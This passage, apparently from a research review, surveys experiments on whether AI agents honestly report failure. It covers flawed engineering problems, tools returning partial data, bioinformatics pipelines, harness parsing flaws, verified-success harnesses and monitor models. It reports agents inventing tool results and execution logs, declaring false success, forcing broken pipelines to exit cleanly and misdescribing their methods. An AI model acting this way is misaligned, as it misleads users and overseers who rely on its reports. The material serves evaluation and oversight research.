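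In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push up on it but not pull it down. The loads on the beam lift its left end by 3.49 mm. In the valid version, a gauge at that end gives a matching reading. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm, which cannot happen under those loads. Two independent numerical methods checked every answer, and a third program checked the planted flaw in three of the five families of problems.

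Fourteen models worked on 30 such pairs. They had no tools, so the experiment tests models more than agents. Each reply had to end with a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions contained no hint that a problem might be flawed. A model counted as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

Yang and Wang also measured how often each model rejected the flawed version when it had solved the valid one. Opus 4.8, for example, solved 25 valid versions and rejected the flawed twins of only 5 of them. The last column comes from a second round of runs about a day later.

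| Model | Valid versions solved (of 30) | Flawed twins of those, rejected | All flawed versions rejected (of 30) | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 1 (6%) | 3 | 0 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 5 (20%) | 7 | 9 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 22 (76%) | 23 | 12 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 26 (93%) | 28 | 27 of 30 |

Sonnet 5.5 rejected far more flawed problems than Opus 4.8, although it belongs to a cheaper tier and the two solved similar numbers of valid problems. It also did far better than Sonnet 5, its predecessor in the same tier. Release date therefore seems to explain these differences in honesty better than price does.

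The Opus results are less stable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three early runs, but only 12 in the second round, when Opus 4.8 rejected 9. Opus 5 still solved almost as many valid problems as before. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic changed the model it was serving or whether Opus 5 varies more than it did across the first three runs. The Sonnet difference appeared again in the second round, but in few pairs, because a usage limit cut Sonnet 5's runs short and six of its 16 calls ended without a reply.

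Release date isn't the whole explanation either. GPT-5.5, the oldest of OpenAI's closed models in the comparison, rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems, and the newer ones rejected 29 or 30. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved only 16, while Opus 4.8 solved 19. As in Lee and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's training could explain these high rejection rates, but so could its harness.

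Among the newest Claude models, price made little difference. Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 problems, Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, and Fable 5.1, the most expensive, rejected 27. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 20 and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 22. With only 30 problems per model, the differences within each company's models are too small to mean much.

#### Small models and the effect of a warning

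The results for the two weakest models show why the valid versions are necessary. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems, more than Opus 4.8, but this isn't evidence of better judgement because it also rejected 14 valid ones, each time citing the difficulty of calculating by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only 2 flawed problems. Neither model solved any of the 25 separate valid problems, so these results can't distinguish a small model's honesty from its lack of ability.

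An easier set of 20 pairs is more useful for that. Haiku rejected 3 of the 20 flawed problems under the ordinary instructions. With instructions to check for flaws and the option of reporting "flawed" as a status, it rejected 17, but it also rejected 2 valid problems. Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the flawed problems under the ordinary instructions and all 20 with the warning. The warning removed most of the gap between a small model from 2025 and one of the best current ones. Haiku could evidently spot most of these flaws, but without the warning it either did not look for them or did not act on them.

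#### "Solved", with a note

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems in the first round. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it answered a corrected version of the problem and gave the status as "solved". For instance, Fable noted that the gauge reading in the beam problem was inconsistent with the rest of the data, then set the reading aside and calculated the lift.

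An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction and might find it helpful, but a program that read only the status would record a false success. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the surrounding text and was missing even from the field for the model's reasons. These replies contain no fabrication, since the calculations are real and the model disclosed the change, but they can become misleading when a pipeline passes on only part of them.

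Older and smaller models failed differently. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran the check that would have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from the result. In the beam problem, it decided that the gauge reading proved the end had stayed down. Haiku did not examine the flaw in 21 problems. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its misses, but in 5 of those it still returned numbers for the impossible situation. Language models sorted the replies into these types, and no human expert checked their labels.

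In the second round, Yang and Wang also tried replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. They did not tell the models to check anything.

| Model | Flawed rejected, "cannot solve" | Flawed rejected, "flawed" | Valid solved, "cannot solve" | Valid solved, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 | 19 |
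| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The change almost eliminated the differences between these four models on flawed problems. A model that can solve most of a problem may be less likely to report that it "cannot solve" it than to report that the problem is wrong. Asking for a defect type may also have prompted the models to look for one. However, three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new field, and for Sonnet 5.5 that loss slightly outweighed the gain on flawed ones. A comparison that gives models only one way to stop may therefore measure their reaction to that wording as much as their honesty.

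### Tools that return half the data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, included obstacles that are much easier to overlook than an empty file. They gave agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool call in each task go wrong. The nine faults include a file the agent has no permission to read, a locked database, and a "partial success", in which the tool returns only some of the data without reporting an error.

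Each task is obstructed but still possible, because another route leads to the right answer. The agent can find that route or report that the data are unavailable. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct one.

Two of the four agents ran on Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight family from 2024, one on a small version and one on a mid-sized version. The third ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model at the time, and the fourth on DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model much newer than Llama 3.1 and trained to reason at length. None ran on a closed flagship model. Each agent had 525 runs with a fault. The last column, calculated from the others, gives wrong answers as a share of all answers that stated a result.

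| Model | Correct | Wrong or unsupported answer | Honest failure | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |

Haiku gave wrong answers as often per run as the larger Llama, but a considerably smaller share of its claims were wrong because it gave an answer much more often. By either rate, it was less reliable than DeepSeek, which recovered from faults only slightly more often but stated wrong answers less than a third as often. That comparison suggests that models of similar ability can differ in honesty. It does not show that expensive models are more honest, because the best of the four is an open-weight model.

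The smallest Llama's 55% of "honest failures" may also include some breakdowns, because Kaynar and colleagues put a run in this category if the agent either reported that the data were unavailable or produced no answer.

#### Why partial data are worse than none

Agents gave wrong answers in 38.3% of the runs with partial data, more than twice the rate for any other fault. When the operating system refused permission to read a file, they gave wrong answers in 15.3% of runs and admitted they had failed in 78.1%. In one partial-data run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales file. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

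Kaynar and colleagues call all such answers fabrications, but $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows that the agent received, so it is closer to a misattributed number. The agent's error was to claim, without checking, that it had covered all the rows. Stating a value found in no tool output is a different error, but the fabrication rate of 5.5% to 25.9% counts both together.

A further experiment supports the idea that the content of the faulty output matters. It kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. With that message instead of partial data, DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% to zero, while the rate for the smallest Llama, the weakest model, fell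 only from 37% to 33%.

When faults were lasting, agents that had retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave a wrong answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that had retried it once or not at all. Agents that went wrong had more often accepted bad data at the first attempt, which doesn't fit the common picture of an agent that invents something under pressure after repeated tries. These figures don't show that forcing an agent to retry would make it more honest, because the agents themselves chose how often to retry, and partial data produce no visible failure to retry.

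Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model, but their analysis supports this only modestly. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in wrong answers and the model explains 3.8%, leaving about 90% unexplained by either alone. The result also depends on which models they tested, and including a current flagship could have widened the differences between models.

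#### Reasoning and instructions to be honest

When the agents did not write out their reasoning before each action, they gave the right answer just as often, but their wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. All four models got worse. Writing out the reasoning seems to have given the agents a chance to notice that a result looked incomplete. Without it, they more often stated a wrong figure where they might otherwise have reported a problem.

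Adding an instruction never to make up a value cut the rate of wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction helped most when the tool had reported an error. It had no benefit with partial data (38% before and 40% after), because an agent that hasn't noticed a gap has no reason to think the instruction applies. A second model that monitored the agents also helped least with partial data.

### Repairs that leave the data broken

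When a step in a bioinformatics pipeline fails because the input file is damaged, an agent can often change the command so that it runs without an error, even though the data are still bad.

*FlowBench*, by Alina Kurjan and Adam Cribbs of the company Entelo Bio, tests this with 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The faults include an empty input file and a file of DNA sequences that breaks off partway through. Some faults cannot be repaired, and the only safe response to those is to stop. The abstract says that models frequently proposed fixes that forced a clean exit and left the data invalid. Cribbs gives rates for some of the models in a post about the work, *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*

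| Model | Unsafe repairs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

Opus 4.7 correctly refused in 75% of cases. The four models with the most unsafe repairs were two small models, Flash-Lite and o4-mini, and two that were near the top of their makers' ranges in 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them except Flash-Lite are now old, so neither price nor age explains all four.

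Cribbs does not give the number of runs behind these percentages, but 42%, 50% and 75% would all fit 12 runs per model. With 12 runs, an observed rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 79%, and Opus's observed rate of zero with a true rate as high as 26%. The difference between Opus and the worst models would still be unlikely to arise by chance in a single planned comparison, but a large gap is less surprising between the best and worst of 23 models.

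FlowBench reports that reasoning models were among the worst at recognising faults that cannot be repaired. This seems to contradict the tool-fault experiment, in which removing reasoning made every agent worse. The tool-fault experiment is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, because it compares each model with and without it. FlowBench compares different models, and reasoning models such as o3 also differ from the others in age and training.

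The same 23 models were also asked questions about finished analyses, and every model declined to answer the ones that the evidence could not settle. So a model that tells a user "the data can't answer this" may still force a broken pipeline to run. A question-and-answer test is therefore a poor substitute for watching the agent work, even when both test whether the model stops when it should.

### Planted traps and real obstacles

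Planted obstacles separate honesty from ability better than audits do, because every model faces the same obstacle. The separation is still incomplete, because a model has to notice an obstacle before it can be honest about it. Sonnet 5 misread the gauge because it got the mechanics wrong, and much of what the weakest models got wrong was also due to mechanics. Scores on the valid versions of the same problems help show when a model failed for lack of ability.

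Real obstacles are often less obvious than an empty file. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that returns at most 20 documents. For one query its database holds 4,772 matches, but the output reads only "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that reports 20 matches has repeated the output accurately, so a checker that compares the two will approve the report. In a test with 30 unsupported answers, three checkers accepted all of them when the tool's output was vague and rejected all of them when it stated its limits. Agents also gave more wrong answers when they had partial data, so experiments with obvious traps probably understate how often agents go wrong when an obstacle is hard to see.

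If such obstacles are rare in everyday use, agents will invent results less often there than in these experiments. For example, if one real task in fifty had an essential file missing, and an agent hid made-up data in a third of those cases, it would do so in about 0.7% of all tasks. The rates in these experiments apply only to tasks with an obstacle, so estimating a rate for everyday use requires knowing how often such obstacles occur.

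The traps can also miss failures that are common in real work. Yang and colleagues found no misuse of test data in 21 runs of the three scenarios designed to tempt agents into it. Lee and colleagues audited 135 papers and found that test data had been used during development in 23. If the true rate were the same in both studies, the chance of finding no cases in 21 runs would be about 2%. The studies used different models and tasks, but a short scenario with one planted temptation may also fail to reproduce the hundreds of small decisions in a long project. The tool-fault agents had at most 20 steps.

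The main gap for anyone comparing tiers today is that neither the engineering nor the tool-fault experiments tested Haiku 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The small Claude model in both was Haiku 4.5, the predecessor of Haiku 5.5. Sonnet's improvement between versions 5 and 5.5 shows that a single release can greatly change how willing a model is to reject a flawed problem, so Haiku 4.5's results may be a poor guide to the small models now on sale.

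## Experiments that change the software around the model

Every failure rate so far was measured with a model running in a particular harness. In 2026 several researchers kept the model the same and changed the harness, or added checks to it, to see how much the failure rate would change, and it changed considerably. In one case, most of the invented results depended on a flaw in how the harness read the model's replies. In another, a rule against declaring success before a check had passed cut false claims of success from 25% of runs to 1%, but most runs with the rule ended before any work began.

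### Answers accepted before a tool runs

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted how often agents reported a tool's result without having run any tool. The agents were given simulated tools for looking up weather, managing a calendar, checking patient records and shopping. The 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to models now on sale, but the cause of the invented results could affect any model.

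Suppose the user asks for the temperature in Mumbai. The run goes wrong as follows:

1. The model writes a request to call the weather tool.
2. Nothing in the harness cuts the reply off there, so the model keeps writing. In the same reply it adds a final answer with a temperature in it.
3. The harness searches the reply for a final answer before it looks for a tool call. It finds one, delivers it and ends the run.
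4. The weather tool never runs, and the temperature is the model's guess.

The closed models produced 469 runs without a tool call, and in 462 of them, the same reply contained both a request and a final answer. The table shows ten of the 13 models. The third column comes from a strict rule that misses about a third of cases, and the last comes from a more sensitive LLM judge, so the two columns don't match exactly.

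| Model | Runs without a tool call | Invented results, share of all runs | Invented results, of runs without a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 8B (open) | 126 of 200 | 42.5% | 97 of 126 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 of 200 | 38.5% | 131 of 190 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (open) | 78 of 200 | 17.0% | 52 of 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 of 200 | 14.5% | 29 of 120 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 of 200 | 11.0% | 28 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 of 200 | 10.5% | 24 of 28 |
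| Qwen2.5-3B (open) | 60 of 200 | 6.5% | 16 of 60 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2 of 200 | 0.5% | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (open) | 1 of 200 | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0% | – |

Models that skipped the tool more often also tended to invent results more often, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across all 13 models. The rates don't follow size or price. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of its family, invented almost nothing, while the larger GPT-4.1-mini invented results in 11% of runs. Among the Qwen models, the middle size did best and the largest did worst.

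Changing the interface can change how often a model skips the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in the original harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, in which the model returns its tool calls in a separate structured field. With native function calling, at most 6.5% of runs could have ended in an answer without a tool call, while at least 17% of runs in the original harness contained an invented result. Gurram also suggests cutting the reply off after a tool call and rejecting any final answer that follows a call the harness has not run, but didn't measure how much either would reduce invented results.

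The model still matters, as the last column of the table shows. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini have similar overall rates, but GPT-4o-mini skipped the tool four times as often. When it did, it usually claimed no result, for example because its answer contained only a placeholder. GPT-4.1-mini rarely skipped the tool, but almost always invented a result when it did. A better parser would help both models but would eliminate the bad behavior in only one of them.

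The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause. Gurram also ran four OpenAI models on 80 other tasks with simulated and real tools. The models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones. The full-size GPT-4.1 had the highest rate with simulated tools, 23.8%, about twice that of GPT-4.1-mini.

A harness can also stop a run too early by misinterpreting the model's reply. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compares two ways of ending a run. When the model had to write a marker to show whether it was finished, 114 of 336 runs ended correctly. Another 62 ended because the model wrote an ordinary message without the marker, and 8 because it wrote "completed" too early. When the software tracked the state of the task and used that to decide when to stop, 164 runs ended correctly, and neither failure could occur.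 The two set-ups also differed in how the agent reported progress, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole gain.

### The same models in different harnesses

Newer models differ in how much they depend on the harness. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests coding agents on 58 chains of requests, first in a minimal harness and then in three others. The effect of switching from the minimal harness ranged from no change in the pass rate, for GPT-5.6 in one harness, to a loss of 29.3 percentage points, for the small open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. These are the extremes of twelve comparisons, seven of which are compatible with no effect. GLM-5.3-Flash also broke tests that it was supposed to leave working in 36% to 62% of chains in the three other harnesses, compared with 26% in the minimal one. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which weaker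 models were also more sensitive to the harness. If that holds generally, comparing tiers in an unsuitable harness will make the cheap model look worse than it would in a suitable one.

Changing the harness can also change how a model fails without much changing how often it fails. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested GLM on the same cases in the harness associated with its model family and in Inspect, a general-purpose harness. On one set of cases in its family's harness, GLM failed by acting too early 66% of the time and by never acting 1% of the time. In Inspect, those figures were 29% and 37%, while the overall failure rate hardly changed.

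*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found something similar with two models in three harnesses. Each harness had its own pattern of failures, which was the same with both models. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. A cheap model can therefore cost more per solved task than an expensive one if its harness uses many more tokens.

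Some of the reported harness effects are probably noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that nobody had checked whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same harness does. It finds real effects for particular pairs of model and harness, but their direction depends on the model, so no single harness is best for a fair test. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark.

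### Success only after a check has passed

Most harnesses let the model declare its own task done. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes one that marks a task as done only after it has run a set of checks and they have passed. Otherwise the run ends as a stall. The checks are part of a plan that a language model first makes from the goal. Every step in the plan has a check that a computer can run, such as a test of the finished code. For each unit of work, the harness starts a new session that reads only a saved file with the goal, the plan and the progress so far.

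Deng uses "fabrication" to mean false success, as judged by a hidden test. All the tasks involve coding, so the experiment doesn't measure invented scientific results.

#### The theorem and its assumptions

Deng proves that the system can't declare false success if three assumptions hold. Let *G* be the goal, and let the plan have steps 1 to *n*. Step *i* has a condition *gᵢ* that should be true once the step is complete, and a check *cᵢ* that tests for it.

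- Sound checks: if *cᵢ* passes, then *gᵢ* is true. A check may fail good work, but it may never pass bad work.
- Enforcement: the harness can reach "done" only if every check on the path has actually run and passed.
- Coverage: if *g₁*, *g₂*, …, *gₙ* are all true, then *G* is true.

The proof is that the harness enforces the checks, so if it reports "done", every check has passed. Because the checks are sound, every condition is then true, and because the conditions cover the goal, the goal is met.

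The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Programmers can verify enforcement by reading the harness's code. Coverage is much harder to verify, because a language model writes the plan and may leave out part of the goal. In early tests, the cheapest of five models had to write a program that evaluates arithmetic expressions and rejects malicious input. Its plan included only a function that adds two whole numbers. The agent wrote that function, every check passed, and the harness marked the task as done. In another task, the plan changed the required file name from `hello.py` to `hellopy.py` and left out the required test.

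This model falsely claimed success on three of its seven tasks. In a plain loop without a plan, the same model solved six of the seven, and the other looked like a false success only because the software had recorded an empty response as a success. The checks had made the agent less reliable because it was following a bad plan.

Deng therefore added an audit that compares the plan with the goal before any work begins. A short script checks for missing file names, tests and safety requirements, and then a language model checks for subtler gaps. With the script in place, the cheapest model no longer falsely reported success on any of the seven tasks. But it also completed none of them, although it had completed two without the audit.

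#### Two rates from the same 3,150 runs

The main experiment covers 70 tasks. Twenty are small functions with an easily missed requirement. For example, a function that joins file paths must not let an attacker reach files outside a folder. The other 50 come from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. Three models attempted each task five times in each of three systems (Autopilot, Reflexion and StateFlow), for up to 600 seconds per run. In Reflexion, the agent criticises its own work and tries again. StateFlow moves the agent through a planned series of states, as Autopilot does, but can reach the final state without running a check.

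| | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Declared success, correct | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Declared success, wrong | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Correct but not declared | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stalled | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| False success, per run | 1% | 8% | 25% |
| False success, per claim | 11% | 48% | 47% |

(Deng's own table has 85 correct successes for Autopilot. The percentages elsewhere in the paper imply 80, which also makes the column add up to 1,050.)

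StateFlow and Reflexion differ mainly in how often they declared success. They produced nearly the same number of correct results, 299 for StateFlow and 291 for Reflexion, but StateFlow declared success 556 times and Reflexion 177 times. Those declarations were false 47% of the time for StateFlow (263 of 556) and 48% for Reflexion (85 of 177), so a user who received one would have had about the same chance of being misled by either system. StateFlow's rate of false declarations per run was three times Reflexion's because it declared success about three times as often.

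Autopilot does better by both rates, but its 11% per-claim rate combines two very different results. On the small functions, it declared success 85 times and was wrong in 5 of them (6%). On SWE-bench Lite, it declared success in just 5 of 750 runs and was wrong every time, so its false-success rate there is only 0.7% per run but 100% per claim. The table may be missing three more false successes, because Deng counts three runs as stalls even though the harness had marked them as done and they failed the hidden test.

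#### Why a model that stalls can look honest

The differences between models are larger than those between systems. The table gives the share of each model's 350 runs that ended in false success.

| Model | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of the three | 2.9% | 22.3% | 64.6% |
| Mid-tier, tuned for code | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Mid-tier, tuned for reasoning | 0% | 0.9% | 6.6% |

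The strongest of the three models, which is also the most expensive, falsely declared success far more often than the two cheaper ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if cheaper models were less honest. Deng describes the strongest model as a small frontier model, so the experiment did not include a flagship model.

The counts suggest a less flattering explanation for the cheaper models. The three models together made only 10 false declarations on the small functions in StateFlow, so the strongest model must have made at least 216 of its 226 on SWE-bench Lite, where it had 250 runs. It usually finished a patch and wrongly declared the bug fixed. The two weaker models account for at least 364 of StateFlow's 488 stalls. StateFlow's software records a stall whenever a run ends without reaching its final state, so a model that was still reading files after 600 seconds gets the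 same label as one that reported it couldn't fix the bug.

The gap remains when we use the per-claim rate. At least 169 of StateFlow's 293 correct successes came from the two weaker models, so at most 18% of their declarations of success were false, compared with at least 65% for the strongest model. But the comparison is still unfair, because the models probably declared success on different tasks. The weaker models seem to have declared it mostly on small functions, which they could write, and to have stalled on the real bugs, while the strongest model declared success on both.

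#### What the checks cost

Autopilot solved no SWE-bench Lite task in 750 runs. Deng attributes this to the time limit and the models, but judging by the logs, the plan audit is the more likely cause. The audit rejected the plan before the agent had done any work in 866 of Autopilot's 928 stalls, and at least 683 of those rejections were on SWE-bench Lite. An agent stopped at that stage can't declare false success. Because StateFlow lacks both the plan audit and the executed checks, the drop in false success from 25% to 1% doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

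On the small functions, where Autopilot did complete some work, false success fell only from 3.3% of runs to 1.7%, a difference that chance could explain. In a simulated room-exit task in *ADF-EA* (2026), however, an added layer of checks removed all six false completions in 18 runs without losing any of the nine feasible completions. That task is much simpler than repairing a large program, and someone has to specify in advance what counts as evidence of completion.

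In the first round of the experiment, a harness fault also looked like dishonesty when Reflexion and StateFlow appeared to declare false success in every run. Deng traced this to an invalid setting that stopped the language model from starting. The scripts hid the error and exited normally, and the software recorded a normal exit as a claim of success. Deng fixed the fault and repeated all 2,100 runs, and notes that a bug producing a plausible false-success rate of 30% would probably have gone unnoticed.

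### A small model with a plan

A harness can also prompt a model to look for problems it would otherwise miss. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested this on data preparation, which means turning raw files into a table ready for analysis. Each of their ten datasets contains hidden problems, such as mixed units, missing sources or documentation that doesn't match the file. One file has one line per date, which lists every company in a stock index. An agent that expected one company per line could keep only the first company and return an ordinary-looking table for a single stock.

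The scoring program checks the values in the table and, separately, whether the agent reported the problems. Chen and Arifuzzaman ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in a basic harness and in one with four phases, and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 only in the basic harness. In the plan phase, the model reads the task and lists the goals, the likely input files and the points the answer must cover. It then does the work as in the basic harness. Next, a model and a format check examine the answer. If they find a fault, the agent tries again or hands the task to a person.

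| | Mean score | Problems reported | Tasks passed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, basic | 0.71 | 74% | 46% | 0.32 million |
| Haiku 4.5, four phases | 0.90 | 90% | 62% | 0.37 million |
| Sonnet 4.6, basic | 0.82 | 85% | 67% | 0.50 million |

The extra phases raised Haiku's mean score above Sonnet's, at about a quarter of Sonnet's cost at list prices. Haiku's lead over Sonnet is less certain than its gain over basic Haiku. Haiku did clearly better in 13 of the 39 settings and Sonnet in 5, while the other 21 were close to ties. The probability of a lead this large arising by chance was 3.5% under one standard test and 5.8% under another. Sonnet still passed slightly more tasks outright. The cost comparison also leaves out discounts for repeated input, which only the basic harness could use.

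The comparison is useful for deciding whether to buy a bigger model or improve the software around a small one. It doesn't show that Haiku is as good as Sonnet in the same harness, because Sonnet ran without the extra phases.

Chen and Arifuzzaman also broke down the gain of 0.18. Planning contributed 0.10. Accepting answers in a slightly wrong format contributed another 0.09, because basic Haiku had wrapped its answer in an extra layer of formatting in 15% of its runs and the scoring program had rejected it. (Sonnet did this in 1% of runs.) So almost half of the apparent gap in ability was a formatting error that one line of more tolerant code could fix. The final check and retry contributed only 0.01, and some tasks got worse.

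Two weaker models gained nothing from the four phases, and neither completed the pipeline. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped after about two steps in the basic harness, and when it had a plan it kept going but without direction. GPT-4o-mini kept working until tool output filled its memory. A plan seems to help models that can do the work but don't look for problems unprompted, rather than models that can't finish the work.

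Even Haiku's better score isn't direct evidence about invented data. When the prompt named a problem, at most 1 of 23 runs for any model fell into the category for invented rows and silent errors, in either of two documentation settings. Whether a model reported a problem depended more on the type of problem than on the model. In the basic harness, Haiku and Sonnet both reported nearly every problem with units but missed nearly every mismatch between a file and its documentation.

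### A stronger model watching a weaker one

Kaynar and colleagues added a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor the agents in their tool-fault experiment. They describe it as stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error had appeared in a run, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent up to five corrections.

The monitor also checked the final answer, mostly with ordinary code. The code looked for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recalculated simple sums, averages and counts. If the answer failed, the agent could revise it once. An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was made up. Its rejections were hardly better than chance, since 46 of the 118 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

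| | No monitor | Code checks only | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 28% | 20% | 16% |

Unlike Autopilot, the monitor cut wrong answers without making the agents quit more often. Correct answers rose most for the two Llama agents, from 19% to 39% for the small one and from 33% to 55% for the larger one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, with correct answers falling by 5.7 points and wrong answers by 6.9. Some of the loss of correct answers may have occurred because the checks sometimes repeated the wrong calculation and rejected a correct answer.

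The agent took about 11 steps per run, and the monitor made an average of 6.4 calls per run to a stronger model. Anyone who chose the agent for its price would also have to pay for those calls. Running only the code checks on the final answer would avoid most of that cost. Even the full monitor left wrong answers in 32% of the runs with partial data, because it acted only after an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) recommends checking what tools return as well as whether they fail.

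Code can also check for unfinished work. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes code that checks whether the agent has made every required tool call and recomputes the agent's totals. When the harness showed the agent where the fault was, but not the right answer, the success rate over 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%. No run that had been correct became incorrect.

A monitor that stops runs should be compared with stopping the same number at random, because random stopping also lowers the rate of wrong answers. Gurram tested a simple monitor that stopped GPT-4o-mini after repeated tool errors or when a number in the answer matched no tool output. It stopped 186 of 475 tasks, 100 of which the agent had got wrong without the monitor. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers, so the monitor did worse than chance. The monitor in the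 tool-fault experiment did better than random stopping for three of its four agents, since their correct answers increased and random stopping can't cause that.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested removing a restriction in their harness that normally prevented agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. Without the restriction, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy on tasks with a permission fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama's rose only from zero to 4.2%. A restrictive harness can therefore hide most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

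### Running the code to test the claim

A harness that runs the model's program itself can compare what the model claimed with what the program does. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. In one mode, the model writes a program that the harness runs, and in the other, it works out the answer in prose.

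In both modes, the model cannot run anything before it replies, so any claim to have run a program and seen its output is false. Ran and colleagues searched the replies of eight model configurations for such claims, and two language models and then two human experts reviewed the matches. They confirmed ten fabrications. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a pair of models with 13 and 70 billion parameters adapted for climate science, two came from the open-weight Qwen3.6 27B, and none came from the frontier models.

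ClimateGPT 70B wrote a correct program, then added a record of an invented grading session with a result of 1.5 million. When the harness ran the program, it returned the right answer, 0.000005. The model passed because the harness scored the program and ignored the invented result. In another case, the same model showed two invented sessions that agreed on a value of 0.05, but its program returned 0.23 and the correct answer was 1.29. Qwen was harder to catch. It listed nine outputs to many decimal places and said the code had produced them, but some stopped matching the real output at the seventh digit.

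This is the clearest example so far of invented computations appearing only in weaker models, but it can't establish how much more often they occur there. The search looked for certain words in the replies and did not cover the models' reasoning, so it would have missed other cases. It also found only ten cases, out of about 21,000 replies if all eight configurations answered every problem three times in both modes, as the design implies. The ClimateGPT models solved only 0.8% to 3.1% of the problems when they had to write programs, so they differ from the frontier models in much more than price.

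Ran and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions affected a small model much more than large ones. They told models to return only code, without writing out their reasoning first. Qwen3.5 9B fell from 63.4% to 52.7% correct, mainly because it often left out default values that the harness needed to run its program. It still stated the right physics in the failed programs that the researchers examined. GPT-5.5 fell by 1.9 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score did not change.

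The frontier models sometimes misdescribed their methods. One problem about smoke from a factory required a particular published set of values for how smoke spreads. GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, used a different set but reported using the required one. The program ran and its output was real, so a check that only confirmed the code had run would have missed the false claim.

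## Reports from agents in use and from the companies that build them

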